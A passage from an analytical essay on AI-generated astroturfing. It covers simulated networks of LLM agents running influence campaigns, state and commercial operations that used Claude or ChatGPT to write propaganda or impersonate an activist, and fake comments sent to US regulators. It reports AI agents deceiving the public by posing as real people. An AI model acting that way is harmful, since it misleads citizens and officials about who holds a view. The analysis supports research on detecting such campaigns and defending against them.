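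Releasing a swarm of AI agents on the public as an experiment would be unethical, so researchers test swarms on simulated social networks. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a network of 50 agents. Ten were operators that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned toward the campaign's side and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw a selection of posts and could post, comment, share or follow.

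The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they also stopped every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a common plan.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
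| Similarity of operators' posts, where 1 is identical (about 0.62 for ordinary agents) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares of each operator post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments on each operator post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues found that telling the operator agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning did. They conclude that agents can organize a campaign without human guidance. According to the main text, the operators received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but according to the appendix, the prompt naming the teammates also added explicit instructions for coordination. This weakens the conclusion, since the agents may have coordinated partly because they were told to.

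More than 80 percent of the ordinary agents that leaned toward the campaign adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts. Opponents took longer. But all 50 agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment measured how readily copies of a model repeat what other copies write. In the commuting experiment described earlier, people and AI agents behaved quite differently when they received the same message. Fake accounts also made up a fifth of the simulation, a share that no campaign could reach on a large platform. The team later ran the simulation with 500 agents, which addresses the small size of the experiment but not the difference between a model and a person.

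*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the swarm paper, describes a much larger simulation. The simulation takes a campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the result. A manager agent advises the operators, who post on a simulated platform among agents that represent civilians. The main comparisons used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and the researchers ran each campaign 13 times alongside a matched run without operators.

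Each civilian holds opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. When one of them sees a relevant post, the opinion moves by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive a language model judges the post to be, γ is the model's confidence in its reading, and d is the direction in which the post pushes. τ is the civilian's trust in the poster, u is a weight for that civilian, and r shrinks the effect of seeing the same post again. The researchers set λ, the rate at which the civilian's opinion can change.

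The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. All three results are statistically solid, but the formula made movement in the intended direction very likely. Under this formula, a post that praises Russia can raise a reader's trust in Russia or leave it unchanged, but it cannot lower it by annoying her, as it might in life. The size of the shift depends heavily on the assumed value of λ. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real persuasion. A run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed only that the software works at that scale.

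The simulation is more useful for distinguishing contact, exposure and changes in what people post about, which a count of posts would combine. The operators had contact with about half the civilians, and the software evaluated roughly 50 to 60 exposures from each civilian's feed. By the end, 43 percent of the civilians' own posts in the institutions campaign were on its topic, compared with 4 percent in the campaign about Russia and insects. Defenders could use such runs to work out what to look for, but they would need to replace λ with a value measured in real people to learn whether the fakes would succeed.

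### Campaigns that investigators have found

In September 2026, The New York Times reported the closest known match to a swarm. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms built agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false claims about politics. US officials and outside experts traced the activity to these groups. The officials called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

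One of the firms, IntelEye in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He says the company bought 10,000 accounts, got about a tenth of them working, and had the agents post comments meant to boost engagement, with little success. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with work for a client who wanted to stir up conflict. In either case, the accounts interacted with real voters who did not know the accounts were run by AI agents.

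In Iran's campaigns, more accounts did not bring more followers. The Record reports that Meta removed about 300 Iranian accounts and pages late in 2025. Their fake personas had about 41,000 followers on Instagram and very little engagement from real users. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a later network of only 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers. This network may overlap with the Iranian activity in the Times investigation. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities and posted memes, some made with AI, against Republicans and about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also proposed working together with politicians and news outlets, but none agreed. Meta called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

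AI companies see campaigns while people are still writing the material. Investigators compare campaigns using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. In Category One, a campaign stays within one community on one platform. The middle categories cover spread to several platforms and communities, and then to other media such as newspapers or radio. In Category Five, celebrities pass the material on, and in Category Six, the campaign provokes a government response or a call to violence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the Anthropic report both use the scale.

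| Campaign | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, one operator | Batches of 50 tweets that favored the government | One |
| China, "Tech and Tariffs" | Short comments and cartoons on X against US tariffs | One |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites with 8,913 articles | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology firm | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site aimed at Malaysia | Two |
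| Iranian exile opposition group | Conversations in the name of a real activist; coordinated Instagram accounts | Two |
| Bangladesh, one operator | Invented news for livestreams aimed at rural viewers | Three |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts; testimony for others to give at the UN | Three |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four |

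The categories and attributions are the companies' own judgments. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi campaign in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience.

The French agency's sites posed as local newsrooms in about 20 languages and used invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and the agency had more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. Claude wrote some of the articles and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers. The sites' politics varied by country, so Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling its services to whoever paid. The sites favored the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not establish who the customers were. Most of the articles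 had very few readers.

The Turkish firm used Claude to build its platform for Malaysia and sold access to it. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to find sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies. Its operator could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. The firm's own tools recorded millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not check that figure and found no spread into real communities. Bought views are the online equivalent of a hired crowd, and they cost far less than a real crowd's travel and wages.

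In the Iranian exile case, the operators relied on the trust people already had in a known activist. An AI agent learned his style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking to an AI. Anthropic traced the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and its political wing. This tactic threatens organizers more directly than a thousand strangers praising a minister, because people with high thresholds for joining a protest turn out when a friend messages them.

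None of these cases fully matches the swarm paper's definition. In most of them, people chose the message and Claude wrote or edited the text. The exile group's agents kept long-term memories and worked for stretches without anyone directing each session, but a committee approved the output. The Bangladeshi operator had automated nearly everything except the judgment, and the programs produced headlines in batches of 15 without adapting to how people responded.

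### A foreign campaign on an American grievance

The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, which OpenAI described in June 2026, shows how a fake campaign can attach itself to a real one. Its operators, who probably worked at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, used ChatGPT to write as Americans from many walks of life. They posted comments and comic strips on X arguing that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills, next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. It rated a second Chinese campaign, on technology and tariffs, Category One.

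OpenAI depends on data centers, so it gains if the public associates data centers' opponents with Beijing. But it acknowledges that concerns about energy prices and local effects existed before the campaign. Local residents were already organizing against data centers and didn't need fake supporters to do so. The accounts added a few comments to an existing debate among Americans, and there is no sign that they changed its course.

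### What fake campaigns have achieved

The first cases the companies published had much the same results. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of five campaigns rated above Category Two. On this evidence, two years of much better models have not brought fake campaigns many more real readers. The radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it already had a transmitter and listeners.

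The best study of the effects of such campaigns looked at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans in 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans in April and October 2016 and again after the election, and matched their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a summary from CSMaP, the New York University center behind the study, reports that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

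Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human staff, and they expect AI to remove the limits on cost and speed. But the Agency's posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and writing posts faster does not by itself change who reads them. The French agency's 8,913 articles had the same problem.

Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* is weaker evidence about mobilization than about opinion. Its survey asked about attitudes and votes, which don't show whether anyone went to a rally. In the petition trials described earlier, AI mainly won signatures from people who already agreed. The Russian accounts had that kind of audience, and an organizer of a fake movement would want the same one. The researchers also warn that the campaign may have had other effects.

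Some Americans went to rallies that the Agency organized. Two of its Facebook pages called opposing rallies outside an Islamic center in Houston for the same time on May 21, 2016. Heart of Texas asked people to protest against Islam, and United Muslims of America asked people to defend the center. Dozens came and shouted at each other across the street. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee later put the cost of the advertising at about $200. Facebook told the committee that the Agency's pages had created 129 events, which about 338,000 accounts had seen and 62,500 had said they would attend, but it did not know how many people went.

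The largest of these events was a march of thousands of people to Trump Tower in New York on November 12, 2016, which a page run by the Agency had promoted. The Agency's effect on this march is the hardest to judge, because New Yorkers had been protesting against the election result for days and most of the marchers would probably have been on the streets that Saturday anyway. The two Houston rallies are better evidence because no one else had called them. They show that a distant stranger with a plausible page could bring out a few dozen people who were already angry. An AI agent could now replace the staff and software this took.

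Keller and colleagues found that accounts run by South Korea's intelligence service also had only a limited effect on political discussion on Twitter, even though they had state backing and the election was close.

### Whether investigators only catch the weak campaigns

Researchers can study only the campaigns that someone has detected, which could distort their conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 campaigns, 90 weak and 10 strong, and that investigators catch 80 percent of the weak ones and 20 percent of the strong ones. Researchers would have 74 cases, only 2 of them strong, and might conclude that such campaigns almost never work, even though 8 of the 26 undetected campaigns were strong.

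The published cases may underrepresent campaigns that are harder to detect. Anthropic says that it stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect how quickly it acted. It can see only campaigns that use its model, so it would miss a group that runs an open model on its own computers, as in the Times investigation. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that its systems usually block advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. Doppelganger relies on volume, which is the easiest tactic to notice. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of X by a company that sells such analysis, finds that Russian and Chinese accounts are moving away from flooding the platform and toward behaving more like people.

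It seems unlikely that any fake grassroots campaign has so far had a large, hidden effect on national opinion. The Russian and South Korean campaigns ran through the elections they were meant to influence, and the full story came out afterwards through company records and the courts. Neither was caught early for being weak, yet researchers still found little effect on opinion or debate. Campaigns with wide reach are also harder to hide, because posts seen by millions attract journalists and researchers, as the Iranian ones did after the American and Israeli strikes of 2025. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* estimates that narratives from Iranian accounts drew 224 million views in that period but only about 126,000 engagements, or one for every 1,800 views. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion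 as an open question.

A small local campaign could also succeed and still look like a failure in these reports, because the Breakout Scale gives its lowest rating to any campaign that stays in one community on one platform, whatever it achieves there. If the landlord with 1,000 tenants put 50 patient, likable agents into their online group, there would be one fake member for every 20 real ones, half the proportion that Olejnik and colleagues simulated. To stop a rent strike, he would only need to convince undecided tenants that most of their neighbors had decided to pay.

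## AI-written comments and letters to public bodies

If the city council is about to vote on a rent cap, the landlord with 1,000 tenants can write to the council in their names instead of joining their online group. The tenants might notice a neighbor whom nobody has met, but the council's staff may not notice fake letters because they have never met any of the tenants.

### Why officials are easy to mislead

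Many public bodies must ask for opinions before making decisions. With some exceptions, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule has to publish a draft, let anyone send in "data, views, or arguments", and answer the significant points. Planning boards and city councils also invite letters, and legislators get unsolicited mail.

US agencies are not supposed to decide federal rules by counting the comments for and against them. ACUS, which advises agencies on procedure, published its recommendations in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). In a separate statement included with them, Randolph May, an ACUS senior fellow, warns against believing that the number of comments for or against a rule measures public opinion. Agencies seem mostly to agree with him. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 mass campaigns aimed at the Environmental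 Protection Agency and found that they got a limited procedural response but no substantive one.

Specific arguments have more influence on agencies. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to the rules. Where they could link a comment to a provision that the agency later changed, the agency had adopted the commenter's wording in 11 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for provisions that the agency added. The share for all comments would be much lower, since most have no such link.

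Legislators and local boards pay more attention to volume. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that writing a letter takes effort, so politicians have long treated mail as a sign of how much people care. Small bodies also get very little mail. Southern California's air quality regulator usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, so a few hundred would look like widespread opposition.

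Few officials check who wrote the comments they receive. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the law does not require agencies to verify commenters' identities, and agencies must judge a comment by its substance. GAO surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments sent to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, 5 to 30 percent said they had not made the comment. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so GAO could not include them in the survey.

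### Invented people, borrowed names and real senders

News reports often use "fake comments" or "AI comments" for three different things.

| What the official receives | What happened | What the official may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from an invented person | Somebody made up the name and address | The supporter does not exist |
| A letter with a borrowed name | Somebody used a real person's details without consent | The person exists but may have no opinion, or the opposite one |
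| An AI-written letter from a real sender | A real person agreed to send text that a model wrote | The supporter is real, but may have put in little effort or followed someone else's script |

People can submit comments under invented names or use real people's names without consent, all without AI, and a real sender who uses AI isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Using someone's name without consent also harms that person, and ACUS notes that it can lead to prosecution. To tell these practices apart, an investigator has to find out whether the sender exists, whether they agreed to the submission, and who or what wrote the text. For most of the cases below, only one or two of these answers are known.

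### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 after an investigation that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

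Fake comments were submitted both for and against the repeal of net neutrality. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it, using software that made up the senders. Investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million comments in favor of net neutrality.

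The industry campaign used people's names without their consent. It hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to find supporters and get their consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how one advertising company claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, though none of them had agreed to. The company had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach and most of the others from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding.

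Three lead generators together responsible for more than 5 million comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. Two of them, Fluent and React2Media, had used the same methods to influence other agencies and lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). New York fined more companies in 2023, but Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) considered the penalties far too mild. The broadband companies paid no penalty. James found that the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs, but she had no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud.

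The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably did not cause the repeal. According to the campaign's internal documents, its aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests he already intended to go ahead with it.

These comments were detectable because many repeated the same text. Kreps and Kriner point out that only 6 percent were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38 percent of all submissions. A language model could now make each comment different, and stealing names would be as easy as it was then.

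### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether officials would notice text from a language model. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, write more letters based on these samples. They sent 32,398 of the students' and GPT-3's letters by email to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously machine-written letter.

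Legislators' reply rate was only 2 percentage points lower for the AI letters than for human-written ones. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the rate for AI letters was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about 4 points lower. Some letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one in which a writer named Rebecca Johnson introduced herself as a single father.

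The experiment is out of date as a test of writing quality, since current models rarely make that kind of mistake. It also measured replies rather than influence. An office that answers an email probably believes a real constituent wrote it, but may never mention it to the legislator.

Spangher and colleagues have since given five models real proposed rules from 558 proceedings, asked how each rule should change, and compared their answers with the comments people had submitted. Between 65 and 82 percent of the models' stylistic habits and ways of framing an argument matched something in the human comments, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims did.

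The models' comments were also much milder than people's. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims. Fewer than 1 percent of its claims drew on experience, compared with almost 6 percent of people's. Most models produced claims that agreed most with those of government or industry commenters and least with those of labor unions. Telling a model to write as a union advocate did not eliminate this difference.

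All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An organizer who knows what she wants would also give a model more direction than the researchers did. Still, if many people ask an AI to comment for them and let it decide what to say, a deeply unpopular rule could seem to need only a few amendments.

### The Southern California air board

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject two rules to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters, and sent them back to a committee. Two more votes in favor would have passed them. The rules would have required manufacturers to sell a growing share of electric heat pumps and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before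 the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them.

A February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The agency had already become suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. This looks bad, but it might also happen when a platform sends mail on its users' behalf.

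The agency's staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the emails were theirs. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

If those three remembered correctly, somebody used their names without permission. But their replies are weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five people who answered were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being unauthorized, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000. The sample was not random, because the five chose to answer, and someone who finds her name on a letter she never wrote has more reason to reply than someone who sent it and forgot. The 167 who did not reply are not evidence either way, since most people ignore unexpected emails from a government office. The agency concluded that it could not judge the whole batch.

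Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, describes the campaign as honest outreach. He says the agency had explained the cost of the rules badly, and that CiviClick informed residents and made it easy for them to write. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which would mean about one email for every 25 people. He denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers it to clients for personalizing messages. Klink has not said who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

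In a sponsored article, Klink claimed that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink was advertising his own work, and the board was under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many who objected were worried about the cost. No board member has publicly attributed a vote to the emails, and because there were so many other reasons to vote no, it may be impossible to isolate the emails' effect.

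In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, sent the officials' letter and announced it with a headline about "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments", which goes beyond the evidence. No formal investigation had begun then. In June, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that the agency had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails, so AI may have played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. The case still shows that a consultant can deliver 20,000 emails to a board that usually gets fewer than ten, and that the board cannot find out afterwards how many of the senders meant what the emails said.

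CiviClick has faced similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as the senders had not sent them.

### The Bay Area letters

The evidence that names were used without consent is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district plans to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, organized a campaign against the district's rules under the name Common Sense Coalition. It sent emails to the district's board through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI tools. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club announcement reprinted by CleanTechnica, reports that the San Francisco Chronicle asked people whose names were on the emails and found at least ten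 who had not agreed to send one. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called the letter sent in his name a forgery.

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters came from the software company, not from concerned residents. In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. Here too the letters raised a concern that many residents share, the cost to homeowners, so the staff might have recommended a delay without the letters.

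Green also found that Chevron, a member of the Council with a refinery in the area, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Neither Chevron nor the Council would say what the money was for. The payment shows that a company the district regulates was supporting the Council while the Council campaigned against the district's rules. It does not show that Chevron funded the emails the Chronicle checked, which date from 2025. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the Bay Area letters either.

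Officials in Ohio and elsewhere in the United States have also received seemingly fake messages opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### Cyborg propaganda

If CiviClick's account is true, its campaign consisted of real people sending prepared messages. *Puppets or partners?*, by Jonas Kunst and his co-authors, studies a more automated form of this on social media, which it calls cyborg propaganda. An organizer enters an instruction, such as "oppose the new tax bill", into an app. A language model turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of one participant's earlier posts. Each participant gets a notification, approves the message and posts it. The software then tracks which messages do well and adjusts the next instruction.

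Some tools for coordinated posting are already on sale. An app called Greenfly offers to "synchronize an army of advocates". Another, LogiVote, writes a unique comment for each user to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Rules against bots do not cover such campaigns, because a real citizen approves every post.

Kunst and his co-authors describe two views of the practice. In one, participants become "cognitive proxies" who lend their names to a hidden organizer while the public believes it is hearing many independent voices. In the other, they are more like union members who pool their influence because each would be ignored alone, and AI helps those who struggle to put their case in writing.

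Some evidence supports the union view. Federal agencies adopt specific wording, which people without training seldom supply. In the DOCKET data, fewer than one in ten comments from private individuals were technical. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer an AI tool to explain a draft rule and help people turn their concerns into effective comments. Lay commenters would then get some of the help that companies get from their lawyers, without going through a campaign.

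Better writing does not necessarily bring better results. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition site that gave users an AI writing tool. The share of petitions a detector labeled as AI-written rose from 9 to 53 percent. Human raters found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but the petitions were no more successful, possibly because polished writing stops attracting attention once everybody has it. Petitions need signatures from the public, though, and a regulator who has to answer arguments may respond differently.

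Kunst and his co-authors think the union view holds only under four conditions. Poor groups must be able to get the software on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who issues the instructions and who pays. They must also be able to change the text substantially. The operator must be identifiable and disclose its spending as other political spenders do. Kunst and his co-authors argue that commercial products meet none of these conditions.

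They base this verdict on marketing material, leaked documents and journalism, not on data about how participants behave, so it is uncertain how many people rewrite a message before posting it. The condition about access may also be easier to meet than they suggest, since an AI agent could build a simple version of the software for a tenants' association in an afternoon. But finding people willing to post is still expensive, as they point out, and a company can afford that more easily than a tenants' association can.

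The two California campaigns do badly on the openness conditions. Klink would not say who paid for his campaign, and residents who got a message from the Common Sense Coalition could not have told from the name that a business group was behind it. An advocacy group that writes to its own members under its own name would do much better, even if AI wrote every word.

The value of varied letters depends on whether they differ in facts or only in wording. Suppose that 400 tenants support a rent cap and their association asks an AI agent to help them write to the council. The agent could ask each tenant how the last increase affected her budget and put the answer in her letter. The council would then receive 400 sets of facts, and each letter would in effect be the tenant's own. If the agent instead reworded one argument 400 times, the rewording would add nothing the council could use and would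 hide the letters' common source. An association with only one argument can send one letter with 400 signatures, as ACUS encourages organizers of mass comments to do.

The association might still prefer the 400 rewordings, because the landlord may be sending 400 varied letters too, and a council that wrongly assumes varied letters were written independently would find his more impressive. Kunst and his co-authors expect this pressure to start an arms race in which each side adopts the other's methods for fear of being drowned out.

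## How fake support makes real support harder to believe

If the tenants' association and the landlord each send the council 400 varied letters, councillors who can't tell the two sets apart have reason to discount both. If they do, the tenants lose their evidence that hundreds of them care, while the landlord loses little because his letters never showed what any tenant thought.

### Why effort counts as evidence

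A traditional letter to an official took an evening to write, so economists would call it a costly signal. It is informative because people who don't hold the view it expresses, or hold it weakly, would not bother to write one.

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) applies this idea to protest. In the model, people know things about a policy that a political leader does not, and the leader learns from the size of the protest. Self-interested people may take part despite the temptation to free-ride. But the leader learns little from apathetic people, who stay home, or from extremists who protest regardless of what they know in order to manipulate the decision. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann 1994), voters learn from the protest instead. Protest before an election can keep them from voting mistakenly, but it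 can also add noise.

A protest may also work by attracting attention. Rasmusen (1993) suggests that even a message with no content can lead a politician to study an issue and change position as a result. Officials who respond in this way are harder to fool, since a fake campaign would only get them to study the facts, but fake campaigns can still use up their limited time.

### An invented example

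Suppose that a regional agency proposes a rule and thinks it equally likely that most residents object and that they don't. All the figures here are invented. When letters take effort, 20,000 of them arrive with probability 0.8 if most people object and 0.05 if they don't. Once the letters have arrived, the probability that most people object is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.94

Of 200 such proposals, for example, 100 would be unpopular, and 80 of those would each draw 20,000 letters. Five of the other 100 would also draw that many. The agency would be right to infer wide opposition in 80 of those 85 cases, or 94 percent.

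Now suppose that AI agents make letters almost free. Real opponents write a little more often, so the chance that an unpopular proposal draws 20,000 letters rises from 0.8 to 0.9. But a company or a small group of enthusiasts can now produce 20,000 letters whenever it likes, so the chance for any other proposal rises from 0.05 to 0.6. Of the same 200 proposals, 90 unpopular ones and 60 others draw the letters, so the agency can be only 60 percent sure that a proposal with 20,000 letters is unpopular. The letters may be better written than before, but they are now weak evidence because they would probably have come even if the proposal were not unpopular.

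A march could make up for this. Suppose a large march happens with probability 0.4 if most residents object and 0.05 if they don't, whether or not anyone writes letters. The table shows how sure the agency should be that most residents object.

| What the agency sees | Letters take effort | Letters are almost free |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 letters, before it knows about any march | 94% | 60% |
| No flood of letters, before it knows about any march | 17% | 20% |
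| 20,000 letters and a march | 99% | 92% |
| 20,000 letters and no march | 91% | 49% |

When letters become easy to produce, opponents who can also march lose little. Opponents who can only write fall from 91 percent to 49, which is no better than if the agency had heard nothing. They still have to write, because they would be at 20 percent or lower if they stayed silent.

### Who can still prove that they care

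Fake support does the most harm to people who really support a cause but can't show it in a way that takes more effort than a letter. They may work nights, look after children, live hours from the agency's office, or fear that an employer will see them in a crowd. If the agency knew they could not have marched, it would not count the lack of a march against them and would stay at 60 percent, but it would first have to know who they were. People who could never have written an effective letter without AI lose less and may gain, because officials used to hear nothing from them and had to guess their views.

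Street protests, strikes and in-person testimony should carry more weight as letters carry less. A striker gives up wages, and a witness at a hearing may have to draw on her own experience to answer questions. Agents can reduce the work of organizing these actions, but not the hours people spend taking part. This is still a prediction from theory, and these actions have limits as evidence. A march can show that some people care a great deal, but not how many others agree with them. Retired and unemployed people cannot strike, and a firm that hires out crowds can supply a small march.

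Officials can also ignore a crowd in front of them. On May 4, 2026, residents of Box Elder County, Utah, packed a meeting about the Stratos Project, a data center complex planned for 40,000 acres. The county commissioners left the room and approved the project while the crowd watched on a livestream. Two commissioners who voted for it later lost their primaries, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*. Other issues may have contributed to their losses, but the crowd seems to have reflected local opinion fairly well.

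### The liar's dividend

Fakes also give the target of a genuine protest a way to dismiss it. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing something real as fake when people know that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described it in a 2019 article on deepfakes, which are realistic recordings fabricated with AI.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents. A control group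 saw no response.

Among people who had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one of the false claims. People from the other party also became somewhat less hostile.

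Other results are more reassuring. When the evidence was on video, the false claims raised support in only one of four tests. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim wiped out the gain, although that gain was small to begin with. Schiff and colleagues also found that the appeal to uncertainty did better than an apology, but its lead over a plain denial that did not mention misinformation was small enough to be chance. Politicians denied things long before deepfakes, so people's awareness of fakes may give them only a modest additional advantage.

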